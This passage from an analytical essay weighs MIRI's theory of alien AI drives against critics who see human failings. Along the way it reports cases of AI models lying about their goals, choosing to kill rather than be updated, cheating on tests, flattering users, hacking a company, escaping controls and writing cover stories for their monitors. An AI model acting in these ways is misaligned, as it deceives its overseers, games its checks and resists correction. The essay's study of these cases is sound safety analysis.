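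The essay also makes two charges that don't fit together. It presents MIRI's theory as making no clear predictions, but also says the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory did predict this, it would be testable, and the evidence so far would count against it. But Yudkowsky expects AIs to be too confused for such plots at first and to hide them later. S.K. adds that no existing model could survive without people, so none would gain by destroying them. The lack of observed plots therefore neither refutes MIRI's theory nor supports it.

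### Alien drives or human failings

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in the supplement. They list six cases that they say look just like what one would expect if AIs had strange drives which usually, but not always, lead to helpful behaviour:

1. Testers found that an early version of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, lied about its goals, hid its abilities and tried to write self-spreading malware.
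2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person rather than undergo an update, or at least acted out that choice.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks.
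5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, sometimes with terrible results.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate, and Hitler was a real person. They think the list therefore supports a theory of "human drives". They add that such behaviour is rare. In their view, anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept superintelligent AIs with similar morals. S.K. does not find human drives reassuring, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. S.K. also argues that enhanced humans would keep most human instincts, and that none of them could kill everyone and rebuild civilisation alone.

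The six cases do little to decide between the two theories. People have done almost every harmful thing one can think of, so the theory of human drives rules out hardly any misconduct. The theory of alien drives does not rule out failures that look human either, especially in models that learned from human text. Blackmail, for example, is about as likely on both theories, so it is almost no evidence for one over the other.

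The supplement gives better examples later. Two models left to talk to each other may drift into extremely strange gibberish. GPT-5 sometimes writes awful prose that other models judge to be delightful. In Minecraft, an earlier Claude model repeatedly walled players into a small box to protect them. S.K. mentions that several models developed a fascination with spirals. These behaviours are hard to explain as human failings, and the essay doesn't discuss them. They suggest that something inside the models is unlike a person, though an odd taste in prose is very different from a motive for killing everyone.

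The six cases also have different causes, and some fit poorly with the book's claim that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict". A model that has learned to please users will naturally flatter them, and one that earns reward by passing tests may learn to fake the tests. S.K. notes that Kimi K2, which its developers trained on checkable tasks and its own critiques rather than on flattering people, was the least sycophantic model on one benchmark. The next best model was sycophantic more than twice as often. Kimi graded itself in that comparison, so the result needs confirming, but it suggests that developers can sometimes predict a bad habit from what they reward and avoid it.

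The Grok case is mostly about how a model followed an instruction, so it is weak evidence about the model's goals. S.K. quotes the instruction that allegedly caused the behaviour, which was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if the model could support them. An employee had apparently meant to adjust the chatbot's politics. The case does show how badly a model can misjudge an ordinary instruction, and that a failure can occur without anyone trying to provoke one.

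The chatbots that encouraged delusions are the best evidence for MIRI's view. Such a model will say, when asked in the abstract, that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful and wrong, yet it may do so hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky insisted on this gap between understanding and acting well in his reply to Barnett. The supplement acknowledges that the model may only have lost track of what it knows, which would be less sinister. S.K. also quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is a decent chance that companies will eventually control the problem with patches that push the weirdness "further from view". If so, a successful fix would not count against his theory, and the continued failure of fixes should count only slightly in its favour.

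### Cookies from a coworker

Models behave well far more often than they misbehave, and the two sides disagree about what that shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say this good behaviour is not much evidence of a model's motives, because developers trained the model over and over until it sounded friendly. Many different goals could lead it to play a friendly character, and they think most of those goals would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them.

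Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and one could even argue that most possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. But nobody should believe the coworker is planning a poisoning without specific evidence of it.

They are right that the number of possible motives doesn't show which one is likely. Belrose and Pope found the same weakness in the counting argument about scheming. But suppose that one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, that every poisoner brings cookies, and that one in twenty of the others does. Bringing cookies then makes this coworker 20 times more likely to be a poisoner, though the chance is still only about one in 500,000. We can eat the cookies because we know a great deal about coworkers and very few are poisoners.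 Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligences. Developers also spend months adjusting an AI system until it behaves well, and nobody has done this to the coworker.

Good behaviour is still some evidence against MIRI's theory. Barnett and colleagues point out that people use these models in a huge variety of situations that were not in their training data, and often give them new tools. Most of what users see contradicts the theory that good behaviour collapses as soon as circumstances change. It doesn't refute MIRI's theory, which predicts collapse only when circumstances change enough or the AI becomes powerful enough. To make that prediction testable, MIRI would have to say how much change is enough.

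Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He thinks AIs with strange drives might keep behaving well, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down power once they are smarter than humans. He shares MIRI's alarm that anyone might need to try this.

### Was "easy to align" ever a prediction?

The supplement contrasts alien drives with the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice", which it says laboratories are eager to promote. It doesn't quote any laboratory saying so. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't state the theory precisely enough to show what it would rule out. If "easy" means that a model will never do anything its makers dislike, chatbots that flatter users have already refuted it. If it means that developers can keep serious failures rare, all six cases are compatible with it.

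The critics have not stated the theory precisely either. Barnett and colleagues call bad behaviour rare but give no rate. A model that misbehaves once in a million conversations and holds a billion a day will misbehave a thousand times a day, and each side could cite that as support. A precise version of the theory would include predictions of how often a given kind of failure should occur, how serious it can be, and whether it should become rarer as models improve.

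In 2023, Barnett offered to bet that models would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people can. The claim is testable, but it concerns models' judgment rather than their motives. He thought at the time that getting an AI to adopt the intended goal was still an unsolved problem, so even winning the bet would not have shown that alignment was easy.

### Patching and the first critical try

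Barnett and colleagues say that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and that no breakthrough in alignment was responsible. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and patched it, much as engineers made cars and planes safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, because their argument is about the gap between weaker systems that engineers can patch and the first critical try. Another page of the supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, mocks the plan of training an AI until it mostly acts nice on the surface and then praying that the niceness lasts all the way to superintelligence.

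Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp gap. They argue that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage. They add that people who gradually bred or engineered much cleverer humans would also have many chances to notice problems along the way. The supplement compares AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues answer that, since dragons don't exist, nobody knows how ones that grew up slowly would turn out.

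The middle stage gives people time to learn, but it doesn't remove the first critical try. That try could be a small step or a leap, depending on how similar the first dangerous system is to the last safe one. S.K. points to AI 2027, a published scenario in which developers improve their models step by step but still fail to notice when one goes wrong, because they can no longer read its reasoning. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but it does show that gradual progress doesn't rule out a fatal mistake.

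The essay's account of the middle stage is more useful than its theological comparison. In November 2025, the essay predicted that AIs would become able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people would then notice problems and correct them. Events over the next year provided a test of this prediction.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not to mention them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a security class.

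This fits MIRI's warning that training can instil something its designers never intended, and it counts against the view that training affects only the behaviour it rewards. But a model made of unrelated alien drives should have learned to write bad code and little else. The model instead seems to have learned to act like a character who would deceive a user, which suggests that its ideas of good and bad conduct are connected in roughly the way ours are. Some developers now try to use this connection. Pachocki describes methods that steer a model towards the well-behaved characters in its training text, but he warns that further training on very hard objectives can teach such a model to distort its good-sounding reasoning to reach the goal.

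In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work on long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Staff who used it found new kinds of failure that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment. Barnett and colleagues say safety improves in this way. But the model's greater ability also brought failures that existing tests did not catch, as MIRI would expect.

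OpenAI's agents also hacked another company that year. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other values they had learned in different settings. Their training had only partly worked. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported new monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff could not rule out a real problem in the next 30 minutes, they were to halt the run.

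OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the precautions that followed, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training. During the pause, the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Weeks earlier, Pachocki had called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the model before it.

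These events fit what Barnett and colleagues wrote about the middle stage. Models resisted control in some circumstances, people noticed, and the company made changes. The events fit much less well with the essay's claim that developers gain control with each round of patches, which would not have predicted that a leading company would have to stop training twice in two months. *AGI Ruin* gives as an example of a critical try an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter there. Nothing suggests that the research model could have built something smarter. MIRI can say that the danger is moving in the direction it expected, but it never predicted such an incident by 2026 or said how many years without one would count against its view.

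OpenAI's position is now closer to MIRI's than MIRI's critics might like. Pachocki writes that nobody can assume an AI will follow human principles by default or generalise from them as a person would. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and admits that new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Pachocki still wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, a plan MIRI considers hopeless.

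*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the most powerful internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

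The report's account of what the models did in tests is an observation, though outsiders can't examine the tests. One researcher's remark that much smarter models will succeed in tricking us is a forecast, and readers who accept it because of the researcher's job are deferring to the researcher's judgment. The sources also may not represent their colleagues, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they know the models better than almost anyone, and many would benefit from a release.

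Yudkowsky's argument about faked good behaviour would lead one to expect models that write cover stories. Such models also support Christiano, who argued in 2022 that researchers would be able to study deception before it was fatal. The evidence counts most heavily against people who did not expect models to deceive. Nobody wrote down real probabilities, but as an invented example, someone with MIRI's view in 2022 might have given a 90 per cent chance that models would be this hard to control by 2026. Someone with Christiano's view might have given 60 per cent, and someone who thought alignment easy 15 per cent. The evidence would then favour MIRI's view over the third person's by six to one, but over Christiano's by only 1.5 to one. Because MIRI and Christiano both more or less expected this evidence, it can't close much of the gap between their estimates of the risk itself.

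The table sets out what each side says it expected and how much of it anyone had written down before the event.

| Observation | What MIRI's side says it expected | What critics say they expected | Written down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models grasp what people want before they match humans in science | A superintelligence would understand us, but might not care | Good judgment about outcomes makes part of alignment easier | MIRI distinguished understanding from caring by 2017 but did not predict the timing. Barnett made his argument after GPT-4 appeared. |
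| Models behave well in most ordinary use | Training for a friendly appearance produces one | Training mostly gives developers what they train for | Partly. Soares said in 2022 that he would not count good answers to moral questions against his view. Neither side gave a rate. |
| Models flatter users and cheat on tests | AIs learn stand-ins for the intended goal | These are human failings, and rare | MIRI had predicted stand-ins in general, but not these. The "human drives" reading came afterwards. |
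| Models deceive or blackmail in tests | Capable AIs will protect themselves and hide their aims | Christiano: researchers can study deception early | Yes, on both sides by 2022, without dates or rates. |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Training has effects nobody intended | A model's ideas of good and bad conduct are connected | Only MIRI's general warning. Neither side had predicted this result. |
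| Models escape some controls in 2026, and OpenAI pauses training | Control gets harder as AI becomes more capable | AIs pass through a middle stage in which people can correct mistakes | Yes, in broad terms: MIRI by 2022, Barnett and colleagues in 2025. Neither gave a date. |
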